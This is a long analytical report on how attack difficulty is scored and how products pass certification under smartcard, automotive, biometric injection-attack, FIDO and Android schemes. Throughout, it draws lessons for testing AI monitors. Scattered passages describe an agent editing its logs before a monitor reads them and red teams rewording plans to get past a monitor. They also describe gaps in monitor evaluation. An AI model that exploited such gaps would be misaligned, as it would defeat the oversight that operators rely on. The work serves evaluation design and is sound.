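ENISA calls an attack "not practical" when it works in principle but would take too long to be useful. An attack with this rating on any factor counts as beyond the reach of even a high-potential attacker.

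The time limit depends on what the attacker would gain. If a card contains only its owner's keys and the bank cancels them within days of a reported loss, an attack that takes a week is not practical. But if the card contains a key that works across the whole system, even a year-long attack could be worthwhile. ENISA suggests three to five years as a general worst-case limit, since that is roughly how long a generation of cards lasts, but prefers to set the limit case by case.

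For access, ENISA gives formulas based on *n*, the number of cards the developer expects to make:

Discovery limit = the smaller of 2,000 and n / (1 + (log n)²)

Exploitation limit = the smaller of 500 and n / (1 + (log n)³)

The logarithms are to base 10. For a production run of 20,000 cards, the limits are 1,025 cards for discovery and 248 for exploitation. An attack that needs more than that is not practical.

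In AI control, the time limit might depend on how soon the operator replaces the monitor or revokes the agent's access. The number of failed attempts the operator tolerates before shutting the agent down could correspond to the number of cards.

### One car, four ratings

The car industry uses a version of attack potential in its cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, and has had trouble applying it consistently. *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment* (Greiner, Massierer and colleagues, 2022) describes a parts supplier's first months with the standard and proposes changes to make ratings more realistic and consistent. According to the summary of that paper in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026), the method often gives inconsistent results that do not match reality. Analysts also differ widely in how they understand "window of opportunity", a factor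 meant to capture how much access an attacker has to the target.

Breier and Hou show how much the result can vary even when the analyst makes no mistakes. One of their examples is an electromagnetic pulse that disrupts a car's computer while it checks whether its software is genuine. They assign points for time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment, and a higher total means the attack is less feasible:

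| Attacker | Score | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| First to develop the attack, with unlimited access | 27 | Very low |
| Follower who owns the car | 11 | High |
| Follower who works in a repair shop | 15 | Medium |
| Follower with no right to touch the car | 21 | Low |

The first attacker needs up to six months, which scores 17 points, while a follower needs up to a week, which scores 1. The followers differ only in their access to the car. For an attack with a "major" impact, the risk value ranges from 1 to 4 on a five-point scale.

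This shows that the car standard lets analysts choose different attackers, and that the choice can matter more than anything about the product. It does not show that four analysts would disagree if they rated the same attacker. The other two methods suggested in the standard have a worse problem, because they rate every attack that requires physical access as very low in feasibility. An unlocked service port therefore gets the same rating as a hardened security chip.

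Published accounts of the points table also differ. Breier and Hou give 17 points for an attack that takes up to six months. *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* (Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, 2025) lists 4 points for six months and attributes its table to the same standard. Using 4 points instead of 17 would lower the first attacker's score from 27 to 14 and raise the rating from very low to medium.

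Röttgermann and colleagues also expect different experts to choose different inputs, and write that a "numerical counting system cannot address those uncertainties". They propose calculating time from the other four factors instead of treating it as a separate input, reasoning that harder attacks take longer. They compared the standard's method with a simpler one across all 256 combinations of those four factors and got the same rating in 189. Because the time points came from a formula, the comparison does not show how well either method handles an attack that takes unusually long for its difficulty.

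The smartcard rules avoid some of these problems. ENISA replaces the window of opportunity with the number of cards an attacker needs and assumes unlimited time to examine them, which leaves less room for interpretation. It also scores discovery and exploitation separately, so evaluators do not have to choose whether to rate the first attacker or a follower. Breier and Hou rate the follower, because cars stay on the road long enough for attack methods to spread, but make an exception when there is evidence that each new target requires a fresh search. They also assume that the attacker has the widest access of anyone who could cause the harm in question.

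*WOLVES* (Kamtam, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate the window of opportunity with a simulation instead of expert opinion. Its case study has one attacker and one target connected by Bluetooth on two UK motorways. This method might work well where traffic data are available, but it covers only one factor and one technology.

To avoid scores based on guesswork, Breier and Hou also have evaluators give a protection no credit, and assume that an attacker can follow a known method, until there is evidence of how well the protection works. A description of the protection does not count as evidence. For example, one method of hiding a chip's calculations by shuffling their order turned out to leak information while generating the shuffle. Breier and Hou generally require test results for attacks that would have a major or severe impact and could either affect many cars or defeat a check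 that other protections depend on. Under a similar rule for AI monitoring, a developer would get no credit for a second monitor until someone had tried to get past it.

Both schemes still rely on judgement. ENISA leaves unclear cases of expertise to the laboratory and accepts that the boundary between specialised and bespoke equipment is not always clear. Breier and Hou leave it to future work to measure whether different analysts reach the same ratings with their rules.

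### Effort as a single number

More fundamentally, the factors may not belong on one scale. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, tried to measure the effort needed to attack machine-learning models and concluded that no single value could represent it. They found no consistent way to combine steps, time and computing resources, so they report each separately. In their case study, tampering with half of the training images for a road-sign classifier cut its accuracy from 94% to 6%. The attack took 21 steps and 1,037 seconds, and used 9% of the processor's capacity and about 8 GB of graphics memory.

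The study covers one attack on one undefended model, but its conclusion also applies outside machine learning. Weeks, cards and euros have no natural common unit either. Smartcard evaluators can add them up because their industry has agreed on a table that converts each into points. There is no agreed table for attacks on AI models.

The agreed exchange rate still doesn't suit every attacker. In discovery, more than a month of work earns 5 points, and so does a microscope that costs over €200,000. A university laboratory may already have the microscope, while a hobbyist may find it easier to spare the month. ENISA also expects to revise its equipment tables as tools become cheaper and computing power grows. AI tools that save an attacker time or supply expertise would presumably require similar changes to the other factors.

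Breier and Hou describe a way to compare two attacks without weighing one factor against another. If one attack requires no more than the other on every factor and can cause at least the same harm, it is at least as easy, whatever points the table assigns. For example, reading a key through an unlocked service port takes no more time, skill or equipment than extracting it by measuring the chip's power consumption. The developer should close the port before paying for a test of the harder attack.

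This method cannot rank two attacks when one takes longer and the other needs better equipment, but a pass mark requires a way to compare them. The biometric standard for injection attacks uses its own points table, while UK testers of AI safeguards report effort in hours of expert work.

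## The injection-attack standard: a pass rule based on attacker effort

A bank that lets people open accounts from home has to check their identity through a camera it does not control. The applicant photographs an identity document and films their own face, and software checks that the face is live and matches the document. A fraudster could play a deepfake (a synthetic video of the victim) on a second screen held up to the phone. But the best spoof detectors easily recognise a screen, according to *Injection attack* (Carta, 2025), a set of slides by the editor of the European and international standards on the subject. Filming a screen also makes the picture worse. The fraudster can avoid both problems by sending the video straight to the bank's app as if it came from the camera. This is called an injection attack, because the attacker replaces the sensor's data instead of showing the sensor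 something false.

ISO/IEC 30107, the series that includes the spoof-detection standard, does not cover injection. Its first part lists nine points where someone can attack a biometric system, and the series deals only with the first, the sensor. Injection happens at the second, between the sensor and the software that extracts features from the sample. A product can have low error rates under the spoof-detection standard and still accept any video that bypasses the sensor. Tests of AI monitors could leave a similar gap. If testers measure only how well a monitor judges an agent's logs, they won't notice that the agent can edit the logs before the monitor reads them.

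An attacker needs false data and a way to get it into the system. ISO/IEC's April 2025 draft standard, *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection*, sorts injection methods into two groups. Some imitate a camera, for example with software that the computer treats as a webcam. Others replace the genuine images on their way from the camera, for example by intercepting the app's request for a picture and returning a different one. The false data might be a stolen recording, a face swap that follows the attacker's own movements, or a fully synthetic face. Phones are harder to attack than computers because the attacker usually has to remove some of the phone's protections and work out how the app operates.

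ISO/IEC recommend that developers defend against both the injection method and the injected material. A product might look for virtual cameras and modified phones, and examine the video for traces of editing. It might also ask the user to turn their head in a random sequence of directions. ISO/IEC suggest that more than a hundred possible sequences can stop attackers from preparing videos in advance. This would be useful because prepared videos tend to be better than live face swaps, which usually have visible flaws.

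Injection is also easier to repeat. Someone with a silicone mask has to wear it in front of a camera each time, while an attacker who can push data into a system can do so again at volume, as experts from the European Association for Biometrics warn in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. Carta cites a 783% rise in injection attacks in 2024, but the figure comes from iProov, which sells protection against them, and without a starting number it gives little indication of how common they are.

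### A European specification and an unfinished international standard

Work on a European specification began in September 2021, and CEN, the European standards committee, published it as CEN/TS 18099 in November 2024. Its opening pages, in iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection*, describe it as provisional. It is initially valid for three years, and after two years CEN asks its members whether to make it a full European standard.

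The international version, ISO/IEC 25456, started from the European text. ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456* (2024) put the project to a vote in October 2024, with a target publication date of July 2027. It already contained the points tables, score bands and pass rule in the April 2025 draft. Comments on that draft closed on 6 June 2025. A search up to December 2026 found no newer public draft, and ISO/IEC's project page lists the standard as a working draft. In July 2026, the European Association for Biometrics expected the standard to keep a system of weights for attack difficulty. Its experts were also discussing a minimum list of injection methods, so the details may well change before publication.

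Laboratories are already testing against the European specification. CLR Labs, a French laboratory that Carta directs, issued the first certificate soon after the specification appeared, according to Biometric Update's *Unissey first to receive Injection Attack Detection certification*. iBeta, a US laboratory, launched its own tests in June 2026. The main account of that launch, Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), is a sponsored article, but it gives examples of the attacks. At the middle level of difficulty, testers inject video through a virtual webcam or an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. At the highest level, they alter the core of a phone's operating system or build a custom version of Android.

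EU rules are creating much of the demand. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1566* (2025) makes an ETSI standard the reference for how certain companies must verify people's identities before issuing electronic certificates. The regulation applies from 19 August 2027. The ETSI standard refers to CEN/TS 18099 for security testing. Singal (2026), in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*, reports an earlier deadline, the end of 2026, for tests under the ETSI rules.

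Government agencies want more technical detail in CEN/TS 18099, the specification these rules depend on, and complain that the wording of current requirements leaves room for interpretation, according to Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet onboarding can't wait for biometrics security standards completion*. The April 2025 draft has several examples of such wording.

### Seven factors and their points

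The draft adapts the smartcard method of rating attacks, in which evaluators add separate scores for discovery and exploitation. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the discovery points first and the exploitation points second.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Time, in working days | Under an hour 0/0; under a day 1/3; under 3 days 2/4; under 7 days 3/6; under 25 days 6/8; over 25 days 10/10 |
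| Expertise | Layperson 0/0; proficient 2/2; expert 5/4; experts from several fields 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0/0; restricted 2/2; sensitive 4/3; critical 6/5 |
| Equipment | Standard 0/0; specialised 2/4; bespoke 4/6; several bespoke items 6/10 |
| Access to the product | Easy 0/0; moderate 2/2; difficult 4/4 |
| Access to the victim's biometric features | Not needed or easy 0/0; moderate 4/4; difficult 8/8 |
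| Scrutiny during the attack | None 0/0; overseen 2/3 |

The last two factors, access to the victim's features and scrutiny, are new. Access is easy if the attacker can find a usable face or voice online, moderate if the attacker has to get samples through contact with the victim, such as a trick, and difficult if it requires the victim's cooperation and special equipment. For scrutiny, "overseen" means a trained operator makes a fairly quick remote check.

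The standard rates the attacker's access to the product instead of the number of smartcards an attacker needs. In discovery, the rating depends on whether an ordinary person can buy the product to practise on. In exploitation, it depends on factors such as limits on the number of attempts and whether the attacker has to adjust the attack to unknown settings.

Time counts for more under this draft than it does with smartcards. A discovery phase of more than 25 working days earns 10 points, while more than a month of work on a smartcard normally earns 5. Time is also the factor that better tools are most likely to reduce, so scores under this draft may go out of date faster.

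The total puts the attack in one of these bands:

| Total score | Rating of the attack |
|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | No rating |
| 10 to 19 | Basic |
| 20 to 29 | Enhanced basic |
| 30 to 39 | Moderate, also called substantial |
| 40 and above | High |

Suppose a layperson spends an afternoon setting up free webcam software and injects a photo of the victim from social media. Discovery scores 1 point for time, and a repeat that takes a few minutes scores nothing, so the attack has no rating. A product still has to stop unrated attacks at every level of certification, because almost anyone can carry them out.

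As with smartcards, evaluators can also rate an attack "not practical" because of a single factor, which here can be time, equipment or scrutiny. For instance, an attack might get this rating if a guard stands beside the user and checks them thoroughly. ISO/IEC describe these attacks as beyond an ordinary attacker but possible for a powerful organisation such as an intelligence agency.

### What each level of testing requires

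Developers can seek one of three levels of certification:

| | Basic | Substantial | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum kinds of injected material | None | 10 | 15 |
| Minimum injection methods | None | 2 | 3 |
| Person-days | Self-assessment, or 2 to 3 | 25 | At least 30 |
| Attacks the product must stop | Scores up to 19 | Scores up to 39 | All except those rated not practical |

The Basic level requires only a statement from the developer or a laboratory that the product meets certain technical requirements, and involves no attacks. For the other two levels, the person-days cover the whole evaluation, including paperwork, building the attacks and writing the report, so far fewer than 25 days remain for attacking the product.

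Before testing starts, the laboratory approves the security target, a document that describes the product, its defences and the threats it faces. The developer may write this document and has an incentive to leave out inconvenient threats. To limit the effect of any omissions, the laboratory chooses the attacks and must include some that the security target does not list.

If the laboratory cannot get any injection method to work in the time available, it does not have to make deepfakes or other material to inject. This is reasonable as a test of the full system, because a deepfake that never reaches the software does no harm. David Yambay of iBeta agrees, saying in the June 2026 article that it doesn't matter which part of a system stops the attack. But the rule also means a product can pass without anyone testing whether it recognises a deepfake. If someone later finds a new way to inject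 data, the second line of defence may turn out to be weak. An AI operator with a strong access restriction and a mediocre monitor behind it would have the same problem.

The draft is inconsistent about the minimum number of attacks. Its table of levels requires 10 kinds of injected material at Substantial and 15 at High, but its text requires at least 10 "attack types" at both levels. ISO/IEC define an attack type here as a combination of an injection method and a kind of material. A laboratory could therefore satisfy the text by using five kinds of deepfake with two injection methods each, although five is only half the number of kinds that the table requires at Substantial.

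Laboratories number the levels differently. The draft and iBeta call High "Level 3", while Ingenium, another laboratory, calls it "Level 2", according to Biometric Update's *iProov certified for biometric deepfake protection with Ingenium IAD test*. Buyers should therefore go by a level's name rather than its number.

### Why two successes are enough to fail a product

A product must meet two conditions to pass. The first is that its false alarm rate must correspond to the figure in the security target. The laboratory measures this rate over at least 300 legitimate transactions, and ISO/IEC recommend a maximum of 15%.

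This ceiling is generous, since it allows a product to reject 45 of 300 legitimate users. The sample is also fairly small. If the true rate is 15% and the transactions are independent, the measured rate could easily fall between 11% and 19%. For an AI monitor, a 15% rate would be unworkable in most settings, because an agent that takes 10,000 normal actions a day would set off 1,500 false alarms.

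The standard is unclear about how binding the ceiling is. The annex that sets out the pass rule only recommends the ceiling, but under an earlier clause an evaluator could not give a positive result if the rate were too high, "for instance if it exceeds 15%".

The formula for full systems contains a more serious mistake. The draft uses the false non-match rate, which should count genuine users the system fails to recognise, but its formula counts only those the system flags as attackers. A system that failed to recognise half of its genuine users, but flagged none of them as attackers, would score a perfect zero. Less seriously, the conformance clause requires evaluators to follow clauses 8 to 13, although the draft ends at clause 11. Such mistakes are normal in a first working draft, and the committee may already have corrected them.

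Under the second condition, a successful attack counts against the product only if the laboratory can reproduce it. One success completes the discovery phase, and at least one more completes the exploitation phase. The evaluators then rate the attack, and the product fails if the rating is at or below the level of the evaluation. If the rating is higher, the product can still pass, and the attack becomes a "residual risk". In the draft's example, a product passes at Substantial even though an attack rated High succeeded against it.

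This pass rule resembles the Common Criteria rule for spoof detectors and is quite different from a limit on error rates. The draft has formulas for false alarms but none for misses. In Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*, ISO committee member Andrew Hughes says that biometrics experts want statistics from large evaluations, while security experts ask, "did I get in or not?" ISO created a joint working group because injection testing needs both kinds of expertise, but the security experts' approach to attacks has prevailed so far.

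The two approaches can give opposite verdicts. Suppose that a laboratory tries one attack 200 times on each of two products, and that an alternative scheme would fail any product that misses more than 5% of attacks of any type:

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the attack | 25 | 45 |
| Successes in 200 attempts | 2 | 200 |
| Verdict with a 5% limit on misses | Pass | Fail |
| Verdict at Substantial under the draft | Fail | Pass |

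The draft's decision to fail Product A makes sense if an attacker can keep trying. With a 1% chance of success each time, 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. If the product locks the account after three failures, the chance is only about 3%, and failing the product looks harsh. The scoring accounts for this slightly, because a limit on attempts can add points for access.

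Product B is more troubling because the attack always works. Passing it is defensible only if the score of 45 accurately reflects how few people could carry out the attack, and stays accurate for as long as people rely on the certificate.

The result of a rule based on reproducing an attack also depends on how many times the laboratory tries it. Suppose the attack on Product A succeeds 1% of the time. In ten attempts, the chance of at least two successes is less than 0.5%, so the product would almost certainly pass. In 200 attempts, the chance is about 60%. ISO/IEC set no minimum number of attempts per attack, and write that it does not take very many to establish whether an attack works reproducibly. This is true of attacks that usually work, but a laboratory that makes only a few attempts is likely to miss the rare successes that an attacker with unlimited attempts could exploit.

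A clean result is therefore difficult to interpret without knowing how much effort the laboratory put into its attacks. For instance, *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* (Burt, October 2026) reported that a product had blocked every attack. That is better than a pass with residual risks, but its value depends on which attacks BixeLab chose and how long its testers worked on them. Carta, who describes the method as deterministic, also says that no system is invulnerable.

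The upper limit of the High level also needs to be clear. The draft sets no maximum for the High band, so any practical attack that is reproduced would fail a product at that level. Yambay recalls that the European specification covers scores up to 39 at Level 2 and up to 49 at Level 3, but he says "I believe" when giving the figures, so he may have misremembered. If he is right, an attack that scores 50 would be a residual risk at High under the European specification but would fail the product under the draft.

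### How a score of 45 can fall to 33

In a hypothetical attack on a bank's phone app for opening accounts, two specialists, one in mobile security and one in video synthesis, spend six weeks finding a way to inject a live face swap. They use a technical guide that the developer shares only under a confidentiality agreement, and a copy of the software that the developer sells only to companies. A 3D camera captures the attacker's movements. They invite the victim to a fake video job interview to get good footage. Nobody oversees the identity check.

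A second attacker then follows their instructions. This takes two days and still requires an expert, because the attack has to be adjusted to the bank's settings. The attacker also needs a 3D camera and footage of a new victim.

Suppose that a year later, automated tools do much of the work. One expert can now discover the attack in less than a week, and a proficient attacker can repeat it in less than a day. The app has not changed. The table gives the points before and after automation:

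| Factor | Discovery before | Discovery after | Exploitation before | Exploitation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Expertise | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Access to the product | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Access to the victim's features | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Scrutiny | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 18 | 18 | 15 |

The original attack scores 27 + 18 = 45, which is in the High band. In an evaluation at the Substantial level, the attack is a residual risk and the app can pass. Automating the attack lowers its score to 18 + 15 = 33, which is in the Moderate band, so the app fails.

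Nine of the twelve lost points come from discovery, and seven of those come from time. The saving in discovery time alone would have changed the verdict, since 45 − 7 = 38. Easier access to the victim's features would also have been enough. If the attackers could use videos from social media instead of staging an interview, the score would fall by 8 points, to 37.

A disagreement about equipment could also decide the result. Specialised equipment adds 6 points over the two phases, so if the evaluators classed the 3D camera as standard equipment, the original attack would score 39 and the app would fail. Unlike ENISA's smartcard rules, this draft gives no prices for its equipment categories, and it describes specialised equipment as fairly expensive or not available in standard markets. The 2024 ballot text gave voice-changing software as an example and the 2025 draft proposes a 3D camera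 instead, but two competent laboratories could easily disagree about how to classify either.

A laboratory would also probably not find the original attack, because discovering it takes six weeks, which is longer than the whole Substantial evaluation. The evaluators would probably need to have developed most of it in earlier work. Smartcard evaluators can extrapolate from a partial attack, but under this standard an attack counts only if it gets past the product twice. An attack that takes a lot of effort may therefore not even appear as a residual risk.

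Yambay sees the points system as "a little bit future proof" because an attack's score can fall as technology improves. This is true of the scoring method, since a laboratory testing the app after automation would give the attack 33 points and fail the app. But a certificate issued the year before would still show a pass. ISO/IEC note that an attack's level can change over time, but they do not say when to rate it again. A scheme that uses the standard would have to add its own expiry dates or reassessments.

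The buyer may not know there is anything to reassess. The laboratory's report includes a summary of vulnerabilities and is meant to be public, but the developer can keep it private. A bank might see only that the app passed at Substantial and never learn about the face swap. The operator of an AI monitor would need to see both the residual risks and the points for each factor. The operator can't tell from a total of 45 whether the attack is hard because it takes months of work, which a better model might cut to days, or because it requires access that the operator controls.

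## FIDO certification: effort grades, sample sizes and pass thresholds set in advance

The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that promotes passwordless login, grades attacks before anyone tests them, whereas evaluators using the injection-attack standard rate an attack only after it has worked. The alliance's current rules, *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), fix the number of attack types, people and attempts in each test, and how many successful attacks fail a product.

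The alliance runs two certification programmes. One covers the fingerprint, face, iris or voice component of a device that people use to log in. The other covers remote identity checks, in which software compares a customer's selfie with the photo in an identity document. Both use the full-system accept rate (IAPAR) for each attack type.

ISO/IEC included the FIDO spoof tests in ISO/IEC 30107-4:2024, a version of the spoof-detection standard for mobile devices. According to the final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), phones need their own version because manufacturers develop them quickly, which limits the time and money for testing, and because they are usually closed systems, so testers can see only whether the fake was accepted. Evaluators can also follow a general profile, for which ISO/IEC raised the recommended minimum from three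 attack types to six. The draft cites the FIDO rules of 11 January 2023, and a dated reference does not include later revisions, so the deepfake videos that the FIDO Alliance added in August 2023 are not automatically part of the ISO test.

### Sorting attacks into levels

The alliance starts from a list of factors much like the one for smartcards. It drops knowledge of the product and access to it, because any attacker can buy the same phone and practise, and it does not separate discovery from exploitation. The remaining four factors define three levels:

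| | Level A | Level B | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day | Up to a week | More than a week |
| Expertise | Layperson | Proficient | Expert |
| Equipment | Standard | Standard or specialised | Specialised or bespoke |
| Source of the biometric trait | Easy, such as a photo from social media | Moderate, such as a video of the victim | Difficult, such as a 3D scan of the face |
| Examples for faces | Printed photo, photo on a phone screen | Paper mask, video on a screen | Silicone mask |

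The most demanding factor determines an attack's level. Showing a camera a video is no harder than showing it a photo, but the video attack is at Level B because attackers are less likely to have a video of the victim. This rule avoids having to weigh factors such as time and equipment against each other, but it is crude. An hour's work with a 3D scan of the victim gets the same grade as two months' work by a team of experts.

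Laboratories test only Levels A and B, so no FIDO certificate, even at the highest certification level, shows whether a system can resist a silicone mask like the $3,000 one from 2018. For remote identity checks, the vendor has to document its protections against injection attacks, and the laboratory checks the documents without trying an attack.

A grade can become outdated, which matters because it decides whether laboratories test an attack at all. In FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2020), all 3D-printed fingerprint moulds and voice synthesizers were at Level C. In the current version, cheap voice synthesizers and moulds made on printers that cost less than about $500 are at Level B. A deepfake made from a single photo with a cheap, readily available tool is now at Level A. The alliance expected such changes as knowledge of the attacks spread, but laboratories cannot apply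 them until a committee revises the document.

The FIDO Alliance's current grades also contradict each other on voice mimicry, which is at Level B in the summary table and Level C in the list of examples, so it is unclear whether laboratories may include it.

### From 14 attack types to 2,100 attempts

The laboratory chooses six attack types from Level A and eight from Level B. It recruits 15 people and makes one fake of each type for each person, 210 in all. Testers then present each fake ten times, which gives 150 attempts per type and 2,100 overall. Each attempt should take no more than 30 seconds, so the attempts should take at most 17.5 hours in total, but making the fakes adds considerable work.

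Fourteen types can be less varied than they sound. Photos from two printer models count as two types, so a laboratory could fill several Level A places with printed photos. Someone testing an AI monitor could also inflate the count by treating each rewording of a plan as a new attack type.

The laboratory also checks that each fake is good enough, for example by showing that it passes verification on a system without spoof detection. The product then has to stay within these limits:

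| Certification | Limit for each attack type | Successes allowed in 150 attempts | Limit for all types together |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioLevel 1 and 1+ | 15% | 22 | None |
| BioLevel 2 and 2+ | 7% | 10 | None |
| Remote identity checks | 7% | 10 | 4%, or 84 in 2,100 |

Laboratories measure ordinary recognition errors with at least 245 people at levels with a plus sign and 25 at the others. The spoof test is the same with or without the plus. Vendors must use one threshold throughout, so they can't make the product stricter for the spoof test and more lenient when the laboratory counts how many genuine users it rejects.

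Testers normally switch off any limit on repeated attempts. In use, a device might accept five attempts before asking for a PIN. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, an attacker would get in within those five about 30% of the time. With a 15% chance per attempt, the figure would be 56%.

### How the limits changed

A draft from January 2018 was far more lenient. It required an accept rate below 20% for five of six Level A types and three of four Level B types, and below 50% for every type. A product could therefore pass while accepting nearly half of the attacks of one type at each level. In August 2020 the alliance reduced the limit to 7% for every type. In September 2021 it added a lower certification level with a limit of 15%, and in April 2024 it set the 4% overall limit for remote identity checks.

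The alliance's revision history gives no reasons for these changes. Android already had a 7% limit in 2018, and the alliance may have wanted to match it. The 15% level was probably a way to admit weaker products while labelling them as such, but this is also a guess.

In 2021, the alliance also increased the number of Level B types from six to eight but cut the number of people from 25 to 15. That reduced the number of fakes from 300 to 210 and attempts from 3,000 to 2,100. Covering more types makes some sense, but having fewer copies of each makes the result for each type less certain.

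### What 150 clean attempts prove

Suppose a product accepts none of the 150 gelatine fingers that a laboratory presents. Its true accept rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This is known as the rule of three. For 150 attempts it gives 3/150, or 2%. A tester who accepts 80% confidence can replace the 3 with 1.61, which gives about 1.1%.

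The calculation fails if the attempts are not independent, and repeated attempts with one fake usually aren't. Suppose one gelatine finger in ten is good enough that the sensor always accepts it, and the sensor never accepts the others. The true accept rate is 10%, but a laboratory that makes ten fingers has a 35% chance of making no good ones, and trying each finger fifteen times does not reduce that chance. It falls to 21% with 15 fingers and to about one in seven million with 150.

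Real fakes are probably less extreme. A standard correction for clustered samples estimates how many independent attempts the test is worth:

effective attempts = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of attempts with each fake, and ρ is the correlation between attempts with the same fake. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always have the same result. Putting the effective number into the rule of three gives these rough upper bounds for a test with no successes:

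| Correlation (ρ) | 150 fakes, once each | 15 fakes, 10 times each | 10 fakes, 15 times each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 2% | 6% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 11% | 16% |
| 1 | 2% | 20% | 30% |

The middle column is the FIDO design. Testers cannot tell which row applies from a test with no successes, because its results do not vary, so they have to estimate the correlation from other products or assume the worst case. The same problem would arise if a red team wrote ten plans for getting past an AI monitor and reworded each one fifteen times.

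The FIDO Alliance handles clustering properly when it measures how often a product rejects genuine users. Each person makes ten attempts, and the laboratory estimates the uncertainty by bootstrapping. It draws people at random from the test group, allowing repeats, and then draws from each person's attempts in the same way. It calculates the rejection rate for this simulated group and repeats the process at least 1,000 times. The product passes if the upper bound of an 80% confidence interval for the rejection rate is below the limit. Because the method draws people before attempts, ten failures by one person do not count as ten independent failures.

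If there are no rejections, the rule of three applies to the number of people, so 250 attempts by 25 people count as a sample of 25. The upper bound at 80% confidence is 1.61/25, or 6.4%, just under the 7% limit for the smaller test.

The spoof test has neither protection. The laboratory divides successful spoofs by attempts and compares the result with the limit. If it applied the alliance's rule for genuine users, a test of 15 people with no successful spoofs would give an upper bound of 1.61/15, or 10.7%, so no product could demonstrate a rate of 7%. With the 25 people required in 2020, that result would have been enough.

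A product can also pass the simple rule by luck. Even if all attempts are independent, a product with a true accept rate of 10% for one attack type has about an 11% chance of staying within the ten successes allowed. Using an 80% upper bound would reduce that allowance to seven. The alliance points out that vendors aim well below the limits because test results vary. This is a reasonable defence for a product with many moderate weaknesses, since one with a true rate of 7% for all 14 attack types would pass only about once in 10,000 tests, but it is less convincing for a product with a single weak spot.

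The rule also ignores how successful attacks are spread across people. Ten successes could come from ten people whose fakes each worked once, or from one person whose fake worked every time. Both results pass at 7%, but in the second case the product gives that person no protection against this attack.

### Android's classes

Android sets limits at several levels of detail and uses them to sort products into three classes:

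| Maximum spoof accept rate | Class 3 | Class 2 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attack types together | 7% | 20% | 30% |
| Level A types | 7% | 20% | 30% |
| Level B types | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Any single type | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Longest time before the phone requires a PIN, pattern or password | 72 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

Android's strongest class, Class 3, can include a phone that accepts 40% of one type of attack. If the phone stopped every attack of the other 13 types, and each type was tested equally often, its overall acceptance rate would be under 3%. The same phone would fail FIDO certification at both levels. Android strongly recommends a 7% limit for each attack type in Class 3 but does not require it. A phone that accepted 12% of every type would get BioLevel 1 from FIDO and Class 2 from Android. The two schemes therefore differ mainly over products with one serious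 weakness, and FIDO's rule is better for those products.

If a phone does not respond to a fake, FIDO counts the attempt as a failed attack, while Android excludes it. Suppose 100 of 150 attempts get no response and 10 of the other 50 unlock the phone. The accept rate is 6.7% under FIDO's rule and 20% under Android's. When three fakes of one material get no response at all, a FIDO laboratory may skip the rest and record an accept rate of 0%.

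Android testers search for weak spots more thoroughly than FIDO testers. Before the scored test, they look for the best way to present each type of fake by moving it around the camera in steps of ten degrees. They may also bend a photo at the cheeks, change the lighting or smudge the lens. The scored test then uses the position that unlocked the phone most reliably. FIDO testers allow some natural variation over their ten attempts but don't have to search. Android's method is slightly closer to testing against an adaptive attacker, although testers adapt only how they present the fake and not the recipe for making it.

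Android's statistics are weaker. It requires at least ten people and ten attempts per person, and recommends a margin of error of five percentage points, which by its account puts the true rate between 2% and 12%. Its table lists 385 attempts per person for that margin. That number comes from a formula that assumes independent attempts, but 385 attempts with one fake mostly measure how well that fake works, and give little idea of how well a copy of an eleventh person's face would work.

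Critics wanted Android's top class to let through at most about 1% of fakes instead of 7%, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs*. Proving that a system meets the 1% limit at 95% confidence would take 300 independent attempts with each type of fake, all unsuccessful. For 14 types, that means 4,200 separate fakes, twenty times as many as a FIDO laboratory makes.

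In Android's scheme, a sensor's test result determines what it may be used for. Apps can rely on a Class 3 or Class 2 sensor but not on a Class 1 sensor, and users of weaker sensors have to enter their PIN sooner. An AI operator could similarly give an agent more access only after the agent's monitor meets a stricter limit.

### When the vendor knows the list

Grading attacks in advance makes tests affordable and easier to compare. The FIDO Alliance accredits, trains and audits its laboratories, and its staff check that the laboratories use roughly equivalent attacks. Its *FIDO Biometric Certification FAQ* argues that vendors can show one certificate to many customers instead of entering a separate trial for each. Results are harder to compare when laboratories define their own grades. For example, iBeta's *ISO 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Confirmation Letters* describes levels that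 resemble FIDO's A and B but have "significant differences".

The drawback is that vendors can prepare, because laboratories must give them the recipes, procedures and materials for the chosen attacks "well in advance of testing". A vendor could make the same 14 kinds of fake, train its detector on them and pass with hardly any errors. Customers would benefit somewhat, because real attackers also use gelatine and printed photos, but the result would be weak evidence of how well the detector handles other materials.

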